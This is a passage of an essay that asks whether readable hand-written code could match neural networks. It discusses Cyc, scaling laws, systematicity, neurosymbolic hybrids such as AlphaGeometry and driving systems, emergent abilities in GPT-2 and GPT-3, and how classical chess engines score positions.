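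According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and produced about 30 million assertions. Cyc could carry out long deductions and show every step. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, it turned researchers' questions about patients into database queries. But it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. Liu writes that its known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and that there was no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over its competitors. Cycorp published few results on standard tests, so Cyc can't be compared directly with GPT-2.

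Cyc is strong evidence that people working at human speed can't write such a system. Even if people typed in every assertion, they averaged about 15,000 per person-year, or roughly eight per working hour. The 1.8 million years of AI labour in Steinhardt's forecast would be enough for 900 such projects, so if Cyc's only problem was too little labour, that problem may soon disappear.

Cyc's staff could check that a new assertion was true, but they had no automatic measure of whether it improved the whole system, and this probably also held Cyc back. Gradient descent uses the error as its measure, and Stockfish's programmers use test games. Language models that wrote assertions without such a measure might just build another Cyc in less time.

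Another diagnosis is that the problem lies in how engineers join hand-built parts. The blog Conscious Entities discusses the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson, who had built such systems himself and found them brittle and hard to integrate. He thought this approach would reach a limit even if engineers pursued it for centuries more. He proposed replacing the human authors with software that writes and organises its own code, using small components whose workings remain readable.

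One comment under the post relays a more radical objection from Paul Almond, who wrote about AI. He argued that one module can pass its results to another only through an interface that somebody specified in advance, and that most of the richness is lost in this "ontological bottleneck". It would affect any modular system, whoever wrote it, and may explain part of the flower recogniser's loss of accuracy. Another commenter wondered whether the problem was just bandwidth. A wider interface might well help, but in a plain-coded system a reader would also have to be able to follow what passes through it.

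### Exceptions without end

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The AI Frontiers essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott argues that nobody should expect to explain them in about a paragraph, because if that were possible, the model could have been far smaller. Much of a model's complexity deals with the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A summary that omits these cases is of little use for safety, since accidents tend to happen in them. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

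The long-tail argument is about attempts to explain networks, and it loses some force when applied to programs. No paragraph can explain a large operating system, but engineers can open any function in it and see what it does. The long tail of exceptions rules out a short program, though a very long one could still be readable in pieces, unless the exceptions have so little structure that the code becomes a list of cases with no reasons given.

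Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024) gives reason to expect something worse. Wolfram built miniature learning systems from grids of black and white cells. One of two fixed rules at each position sets the cell's colour from the colours of its neighbours. To train a grid, a program switches the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. This training produced grids whose pattern survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. A grid trained by a similar method, with 50,000 random changes, learned to approximate a simple mathematical function without gradients or adjustable decimal numbers.

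Different runs found different solutions, and most just happened to work, with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. He connects this with what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many processes the only way to get the result is to run every step. He therefore expects no general account of what a trained system does that people could follow. Plain code could have the same problem, because every rule in the grids is explicit and a reader could trace every step without learning why the whole thing works.

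However, Wolfram also found a simple solution to the 50-step task, which was to put a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random changes usually miss it, so the complexity of those grids came from the search rather than the task. Seeing and speaking may also have simple solutions that training misses, or they may have none, and experiments on small grids can't settle which. If they have none, the obstacle is the form of the program, and better programmers won't help.

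### The scaling hypothesis

Even if explicit systems fail, networks might fail too. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that networks can succeed in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. According to the hypothesis, intelligence results from applying simple units and simple learning algorithms to varied experience on a large enough scale. Nobody would have to design reasoning or common sense, because a large network would develop them when trained to predict enough difficult material.

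GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and a similar design. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Its prediction error also followed a curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published earlier that year in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When neither data nor training time is the limit, the error L depends on the number of weights N roughly as

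L ∝ N^(−0.076)

A network with ten times as many weights has about 0.84 times the error, and one with 117 times as many has about 0.70 times the error. Developers could therefore estimate how much a larger network would reduce the error before paying for it. Cyc's backers never had a comparable way to predict what more investment would achieve. Gwern also cites studies, including one on translation, in which the neural method does worse than its rival with little data but better with more.

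His suggested explanation is that a large network contains many sub-models, and the ones that memorise are the quickest to learn. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general addition procedure, so it memorises when it has little data. But GPT-3's training text contains far more arithmetic than it could memorise, and eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts all of it is one that does arithmetic.

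If so, it took a great deal of training for the network to find something that a programmer can write in one line. Gwern himself asks why people need to train large models when small ones with the same performance provably exist, and he treats the question as open. Perhaps size matters mainly for the search, so that networks are necessary for finding the knowledge but something smaller and more explicit could hold it afterwards. That would fit Segerie and Gédéon's view. But arithmetic is a favorable example, because much of the knowledge in a language model may consist of idioms, facts and exceptions that no one-line program can capture.

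In 2026 the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, though some prominent researchers doubt that scaling is enough. Most of the doubters it describes still want neural networks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants them to learn models of the world from video and other observations, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wants them to learn from their own experience without human data. Each has raised more than $1 billion for a new company. Yuan Cao, who has raised $13.5 million for his company, wants to bring back explicit symbols and plans to combine them with a language model.

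## The case for combining code and networks

Cao's plan is a form of neurosymbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit symbols and rules. Supporters of this approach think hand-written rules can't handle perception or ordinary language, and networks alone can't reason reliably. If they are right, which parts of a system can be explicit matters more than whether plain code can replace networks.

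### Systematic thought

The classic argument for explicit structure is about minds rather than engineering. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might lack it, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

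A system that builds sentences from parts is systematic by default. If a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then a system that can build "John loves the girl" can also build "the girl loves John". A network might have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the loved, with nothing to connect them. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that nothing about networks explains why one would, unless it implements a symbolic system.

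*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the reply of Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who defended networks. He agreed that systematicity takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network, and proposed a way to do it. Each word and each role in the sentence has a list of numbers. For each word, the network multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in its role's list to make a small table, then adds the tables together. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved is (0, 1). "John loves the girl" becomes a table with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). "The girl loves John" has the same columns in reverse order, and any word that fits in one column also fits in the other.

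*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) cited several attempts to represent structure in networks and concluded that structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. But Smolensky had designed the structure himself, which left open whether ordinary training would produce it.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to produce systematic generalization by training alone. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. They trained a standard transformer on many of these languages, so that it had to infer the meanings of words from examples in its input. On a test with 14 examples and 10 new instructions, 25 people gave the right answer 80.7% of the time. The best of the trained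 networks got everything right when it gave its most probable answers.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then tried one of the trained networks on 100 other instructions that used the same rules, with every possible assignment of words to colours. It got 51 of them right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. It could learn a word that meant "repeat n times" for n from 2 to 8, the range in its training, but not for 1 or 9. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of the 200 validation languages combined their rules in a way that had already occurred in training, apart from the labels. Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore looks premature. But nobody tested people on the 100 new instructions, so we don't know how many they would get wrong.

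Other researchers have looked for symbols inside networks. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, continues abstract patterns in three steps. Early layers replace the words with variables, middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and late layers turn that variable back into a word.

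In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on patterns such as ABA and ABB. They swapped the internal code for A with the code for B and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the other pattern required. With 100 words, the answer changed 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten. Simple networks without attention developed the same kind of code, so varied training data mattered more than the network's design. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly reports that more images of the same kind weren't enough for networks to handle new combinations, whereas more varied images helped.

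Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each word always had the same role. These networks did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but swapping the codes had almost no effect, and the networks with a small vocabulary failed when the words changed roles. A network can therefore score well by using a shortcut. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, still see a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever. There is good reason to write some rules explicitly, because code, unlike training, can guarantee that a rule applies to every case. But training can also produce symbolic mechanisms, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument no longer shows that anyone has to write them by hand.

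### Marcus and the coding agents

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids of code and neural networks for 25 years and thinks the industry has now adopted them. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes leaked source code from the coding agent Claude Code, including a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He considers this classical symbolic AI and credits it, rather than scaling, with the agent's success. He also counts Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a language model run programs, as a hybrid because the programs do an important part of the work.

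Marcus has a good case on tool use. A language model that writes a short program for a long multiplication gets an exact answer in steps anyone can check. The branch points are much weaker evidence, because nearly all software that runs a network contains if-then rules, and counting them doesn't show what they contribute. Someone could find out by running the same agent software with an older model, and the newest model with almost no software. He reports no such comparison. The network reads the request, finds the relevant files and writes the changes, and nobody knows how to write rules for any of that.

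Marcus calls Claude Code's symbolic part a mess, and considers hybrids only a first step towards systems with explicit knowledge and models of the world. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) recommend hybrids especially where people need explanations and structured knowledge. They also call the field a "broad church". If it is broad enough to include Claude Code, knowing that a system is neurosymbolic doesn't help much in judging how much of it people can read.

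Other researchers reject the idea altogether. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", and reports LeCun's view that such approaches are "incompatible" with how networks learn. One difficulty is that gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the error, while an if-then rule can jump from one result to another. Engineers can avoid this by training the network separately from the code, as they did for AlphaGeometry.

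### AlphaGeometry with and without its network

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry. Such proofs often need a point the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, you can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This gives two triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too. Thinking to add the midpoint is the creative step, and the rest is deduction.

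*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an explicit engine for deduction. The engine applies geometric rules and algebra to the facts of the problem until it reaches the conclusion or finds nothing new. If it gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point, and the engine starts again with that point in the figure.

The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine deduce what followed. For each result, the program traced back which points the proof had used. When a proof needed a point that the theorem's statement didn't, that point became an example of a useful addition. This gave 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with extra points, without using any human proofs.

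The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| System | Network at run time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | Yes | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| The same engine with human rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
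| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

AlphaGeometry solved 11 fewer problems without its neural network, or 7 fewer when human-written rules replaced it. There is no equally clean test of removing the symbolic engine. GPT-4 solved none of the problems without an engine, but it is an old model and a different network from AlphaGeometry's.

The network soon turned out to be less necessary than these results suggested. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) came within four problems of AlphaGeometry with purely symbolic methods. Duan, Liang and colleagues (*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, 2025) then built an engine about 20 times as fast, and adding points at random was enough for it to solve 25 problems. Their full program, HAGeo, gives priority to points with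 a special property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle in the figure. It solved 28 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each.

On a larger set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 64% and AlphaGeometry 43%. This comparison is less fair to AlphaGeometry because Duan and colleagues had to narrow its search considerably to fit their time limit. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. So explicit engines can have bugs too, but this proof was readable enough for someone to find the mistake.

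But HAGeo didn't overtake the best hybrid. Ten months earlier, Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) had reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that their system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the past 25 years, up from 54% for the previous version. The new version has a stronger language model, but the engineers also improved the explicit parts. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), they rebuilt the engine and extended the formal language used to give the program its problems. That language can now express 88% of the olympiad problems, up from 66%. If the old version had been equally successful on the newly expressible problems, the wider language alone would have raised its score to about 72%.

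All of these engines need someone to translate the problem into a formal language first. When Duan and colleagues tried to automate this step with GPT-4o, it translated fewer than 20% of the problems correctly without human help. HAGeo can work without a network partly because people had already translated its problems.

### Driving

Self-driving cars involve the same division of labour, but they have to interpret the street themselves. In a 2007 DARPA race through mock city streets, Stanford's car used a hand-written program to choose its actions. The program switched between 13 states, for situations such as following a lane or waiting at a junction. Later designs often used networks to recognise objects and code to plan the route around them.

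Tesla abandoned that division for city streets in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024. The company says one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. But Tesla published no controlled comparison of the two, and drivers still had to supervise the car.

Rules did better in nuPlan, a 2023 planning competition that used simulations based on recorded traffic. The winning team, from the University of Tübingen, built its entry around a simple rule-based planner that drove better in simulation than the learned planners the team compared it with. But the simulator gave every planner the positions of the other road users, so the code, as in geometry, did well with a description of the situation that it didn't have to produce itself.

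The driverless taxi company Waymo now uses a large learned model for much of the work. In December 2025 the company said that this model still outputs explicit objects and road features, and that a separate layer checks the path it proposes. According to Transformer, the model has more than 200 million miles of experience on the road and billions in simulation, whereas a learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving.

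Some of what a car needs to know fits in a formula. In 2017 engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published a rule for the safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car in front and ρ the reaction time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at a until its driver or computer reacts and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at its maximum, B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the safe distance is about 40 metres. Anyone can check the rule, and it doesn't have to be learned from driving data, but a car can apply it only if it has detected the car in front.

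### Weng's proposal

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent wrote programs to play games and control simulated bodies, then proposes a division of labour for robots. Small, specialised networks would handle perception and estimate where things are. Code would hold the rules, safety limits, tests and memory, with separate layers for joints, limbs, balance and whole tasks. A language model would study the failures, revise the code and periodically learn from the resulting data.

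Weng keeps the networks because some things seem too hard to code, and can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python. Weng's proposal resembles the hybrids that Segerie and Gédéon would accept, which use shallow networks for narrow tasks. But they would stop the language model from changing the program after release, while Weng wants the revisions to continue. Weng hasn't built such a robot, and small vision networks may not be accurate enough for a busy street.

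### When a hybrid counts as a yes

Whether a hybrid supports the case for plain code depends on how much ability it loses without its network. Removing AlphaGeometry's network without replacing it made the network look essential, but less than two years later a coded replacement did better. A fair test therefore replaces the network with the best coded substitute anyone has found and allows similar computing time. The result can change when someone finds a better substitute.

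Olympiad geometry comes close to passing this test, at least for problems already in formal language. AlphaZero fails because its search depends on the network to judge positions, and Claude Code fails because it can't write code without its model. Self-driving cars pass for keeping a safe distance but not yet for perceiving their surroundings.

How much of a hybrid people can read matters separately, but lines of code are a poor measure of it. A better test is whether the readable part can catch the network's mistakes. If AlphaGeometry's network suggests a useless point, the program only wastes time, because the proof still has to follow from the engine's rules. A car's safety check, however, has to rely on the perception network's output, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path through them. A hybrid like AlphaGeometry could therefore be safe to use even with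 a very large, unreadable network, but it would count as a yes to the crux only if code could also make the suggestions.

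## The argument from emergent capabilities

HAGeo's programmers could name the one job that their code had to take over from AlphaGeometry's network, which was to suggest extra points. Language models do many things that nobody listed as a job beforehand. Defenders of networks can turn this into a general argument against plain code:

1. Large networks gain abilities that nobody specified.
2. An explicit system has only the abilities that someone wrote into it.
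3. So an explicit system can't become general.

The conclusion also assumes that nobody could write down every ability a general system needs. After Cyc, this is easy to believe about human programmers, but less so about AI systems that write code. The rest of the argument depends mostly on what "specified" and "wrote into it" mean.

### What GPT-2 did without training for it

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, got GPT-2 to attempt several tasks by giving it suitable text to continue.

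To test translation, researchers prompted GPT-2 with several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. A program that swaps each word for its entry in a bilingual word list scored slightly higher. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5.

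"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on summarization by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and keeping the next three sentences the model wrote. These scored 21.4 on average for overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for its first three sentences. GPT-2 also answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest version did no better than 1%, the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where".

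So a word list and a program that copies the top of the article would have beaten GPT-2 at two of these tasks. The results were interesting because one network attempted all of the tasks, and nobody had written code for any of them. Removing "TL;DR:" cut the summary score to 15.0, so GPT-2 did respond to the request for a summary.

No engineer specified GPT-2's ability to translate or summarize, but thousands of writers had demonstrated both in its training text. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, including English passages that quote a French phrase and translate it. Similarly, people who write "TL;DR" online usually follow it with a summary.

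### What GPT-3 learned from its prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how much GPT-3 gained from examples in its prompt. They gave it an instruction with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Its weights stayed the same, so anything it learned from the examples lasted only as long as the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

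| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Factual questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Removing inserted symbols (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reversing a word (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Size is only part of the reason for the better translations, because OpenAI had also stopped filtering out other languages, which make up 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text. In the symbol task, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to recover "succession". This task is stronger evidence, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text and GPT-3 could rarely do them without examples.

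GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10%. Only 17 of the 2,000 sums turned up in a search of the training text, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. Many of its mistakes were ones a schoolchild might make, such as not carrying a 1.

Later models do all of this far better. Gwern describes GPT-3 as learning from its examples, but Brown and colleagues leave open whether it learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

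One line of code can remove the symbols by deleting everything except letters, and another can reverse a word. GPT-3 was worse than code at both tasks, but it could infer from the examples which task somebody wanted done, which those two lines can't.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They list dozens of cases. One is telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, at which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the reason and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design but 540 billion weights.

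The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which GPT-3 scored close to chance but a smaller model, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights, did better, perhaps because it had better training data.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

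| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95% on a ten-step task, it makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per attempt on average, but its success rate rises from 11% to 60%. A model with 50% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, and the ability would look absent.

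Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from the scoring rule, using arithmetic problems for models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. With more test questions, they could detect that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also used a strict enough scoring rule to produce an apparent jump in networks that reconstruct images.

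Some sudden improvements remain even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports on two sets of exam questions, scored partly by the probability a model gave the correct answer. This probability improved only once the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in very small models too, so a model doesn't have to be large to change abruptly.

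The argument against plain code doesn't depend on this dispute, though the dispute matters a lot for forecasting dangerous abilities. Even if GPT-3's ability to add improved gradually, nobody wrote that ability. Schaeffer's interpretation may even help the case for plain code. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes him as saying there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". If a network's ability is only that sum, perhaps somebody could write the parts as readable code.

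### A long list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate parts, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the network has either learned or not, and an ideally trained network learns the most useful ones first.

They assume that the kth most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), so common skills matter much more than rare ones. After a network has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the rest. Adding up their shares gives

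avoidable error ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the error falls with network size in the same way, and GPT-3 followed this kind of curve.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. They learned each puzzle suddenly, but their average error fell smoothly.

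The pattern was less clean in real language models, which ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. The error on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting those tokens takes several skills.

If this account is right, generality consists of a list of skills that a programmer could work through from the top, roughly as the loop of pull requests would. But the list would be very long. The error of these models fell with an exponent of about 0.083, so halving it would take about 4,200 times as many skills. The modules would also have to combine their results, and the flower recogniser lost accuracy at that step. Finally, a skill that is separate from the others may still not be readable.

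The order in which a network learns skills depends on more than their frequency. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue that a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty, and that difficulty depends on the skills it has already learned. Computing an eighth power is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square, because it only has to square three times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a rival model, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes. This model seems closer to published scaling results in one respect.

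Minniti and colleagues also built puzzles out of simpler puzzles. The networks learned the simple ones first when both kinds came up about equally often. But when the compound puzzles came up five times as often, the networks mostly learned those first, apparently through shortcuts that didn't reuse the simple ones. So a network may not reuse parts even when the task is built from them, and a programmer who copied its skills one by one might copy the shortcuts too.

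Their most encouraging result for plain code comes from a small transformer that writes numbers in English words. They identified candidate skills from its training history and assembled them into a readable model that behaves much like the original. However, this was about as easy a case as they could have chosen, because number names follow a few rules that every English speaker knows.

### When "emergence" is the right word

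Most of the roughly 100 papers reviewed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use "emergence" to mean that an ability appears suddenly as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think suddenness is the wrong criterion. In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do, whether or not the property appears suddenly. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and speed without following any molecules.

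An abrupt change is not enough to show emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and nobody would call its sudden success emergent. They also distinguish systems in which complex behaviour comes from simple parts and rules, like molecules in a fluid, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. A language model absorbs a huge amount of text, and the more of the world that text already describes, the less surprising the model's output is.

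To show emergence in their sense, researchers would have to look inside the network. One candidate is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal model of the board. But another study described this apparent model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb.

On this definition, emergence would make a network easier to match with readable code. If the network has organised its knowledge into a shorter description that predicts its behaviour, people can try to find that description and write it down. A network that has no such description, and instead contains an enormous number of special cases, would be harder to match. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that current models are closer to this second kind.

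### Code also does things that nobody wrote

The claim that an explicit system contains only what someone wrote into it is much older than deep learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise.

Search is one way a program can produce results its author didn't foresee. Chess engines find moves that their programmers never thought of. In 1996 EQP, William McCune's theorem-proving program, solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that mathematicians had failed to answer for about 60 years. McCune wrote the rules of inference and the search, but he didn't know the proof. EQP used no neural network, and people could check every step of its proof.

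Systems built from readable code can also gain new capabilities by combining functions. With a library of 100 functions, a program can make a million different sequences of three calls, without anyone having to write or imagine each one. Most would be useless, so something has to choose between them. In Voyager, GPT-4 made that choice, but a planning program can do it when the goal and the effects of each function are explicit.

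Explicit systems can also learn, as Viola and Jones's face detector did. Taken literally, then, the claim is false.

### New moves and new subjects

A defender of networks can answer that all of this behaviour stays within a subject that somebody defined. EQP could find a proof that McCune didn't expect, but it couldn't translate a sentence. A general system must handle new subjects, so the argument needs a claim about transfer between subjects as well as evidence of unforeseen behaviour within one.

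Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point with calculators, which contain many efficient methods but can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can take the inverse square law from gravity and apply it to light or sound. They don't think a good mathematician is just a large collection of calculators. This is a fair objection to trying to reach general intelligence by adding one coded skill after another.

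However, they make the same objection to language models, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown that these models have this kind of economical intelligence. Models have since become much more capable, but solving harder problems wouldn't settle whether they have it, because the criterion is how much a system can do with a few ideas.

The early evidence for transfer in networks is also weaker than the list of tasks suggests. GPT-2 could translate a little because its training text contained French, and GPT-3 could add because its text contained arithmetic. Much of their breadth came from the variety in their training text. An explicit system could get some of the same breadth if coding agents wrote modules for thousands of subjects, and no person would have to specify the modules.

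In-context learning is harder to match. Krakauer and colleagues mention an argument that in-context learning, along with training to follow instructions, accounts for many of the abilities that others call emergent. If so, a system built from readable code would need one general way of picking up tasks instead of hundreds of separate abilities.

Some existing systems can write programs from examples, but only for narrow tasks. Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, takes one or two examples of how a user wants to change some text and searches for a short program that fits them. This kind of search could easily find the rule "delete everything except letters". But Flash Fill can only combine text operations that its designers supplied, so it could not learn French from any number of examples.

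The argument therefore doesn't prove that explicit systems can't become general. But in 2020 GPT-3 could pick up tasks as different as translation, arithmetic and word puzzles from examples, and no plain-coded system seems to have done the same so far. That gap is no objection to Segerie and Gédéon's household robot, because somebody can list its chores, and it is only a weak objection to a program that has to match GPT-2's scores. A plain-coded GPT-3 would be much harder to build, because it would need GPT-3's knowledge and an explicit way to tell, from a few examples, which part of that knowledge to use.

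## Chess and Go: explicit engines against AlphaZero

Chess was the best chance for plain code to match deep networks, because the task is narrow, the rules are exact, and programmers can test a change by having two versions of an engine play each other. Hand-written chess engines had been improving for decades when AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Go also has exact rules, but hand-written Go programs never reached the level of professional players.

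The usual measure of strength in both games is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

### How a classical engine chooses a move

A classical engine combines a search with a scoring function. The search tries every legal move, every reply to it and so on, down to some depth. The scoring function rates the position at the end of each line in pawns, with a positive score if White stands better. The engine then works backwards, assuming that White picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

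Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose White's move A guarantees a score of at least +0.3. If the engine then finds a reply to move B that brings the score down to −1, it can drop B at once, because Black's other replies could only make B worse for White. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are 1.8 billion ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. If the engine always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta has to score only about 86,000 of the resulting positions.

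To see how the scoring works, take a position in which White has a queen, a rook, two bishops and six pawns, and Black has a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight and five pawns. One of White's pawns is close to promotion with no black pawn in its way, but White's king has lost the pawns that sheltered it. With round numbers chosen for illustration, the scoring function might contain these values:

| Feature | Middlegame value | Endgame value |
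|---|---|---|
| Extra pawn | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Two bishops | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Pawn close to promotion | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Exposed king | −1.2 | 0 |
| Total | +0.3 | +3.0 |

Each feature has two values because an exposed king, for example, matters much less once the attacking pieces are gone. To combine the totals, the engine counts 4 for each queen on the board, 2 for each rook and 1 for each bishop or knight. A full set comes to 24 and this position to 16, so the middlegame total gets a weight of ⅔ and the endgame total ⅓. The score is ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 3.0 = 1.2 pawns. Exchanging queens would raise it to 2.1, so the engine would favour an exchange, for reasons anyone can read from the table.

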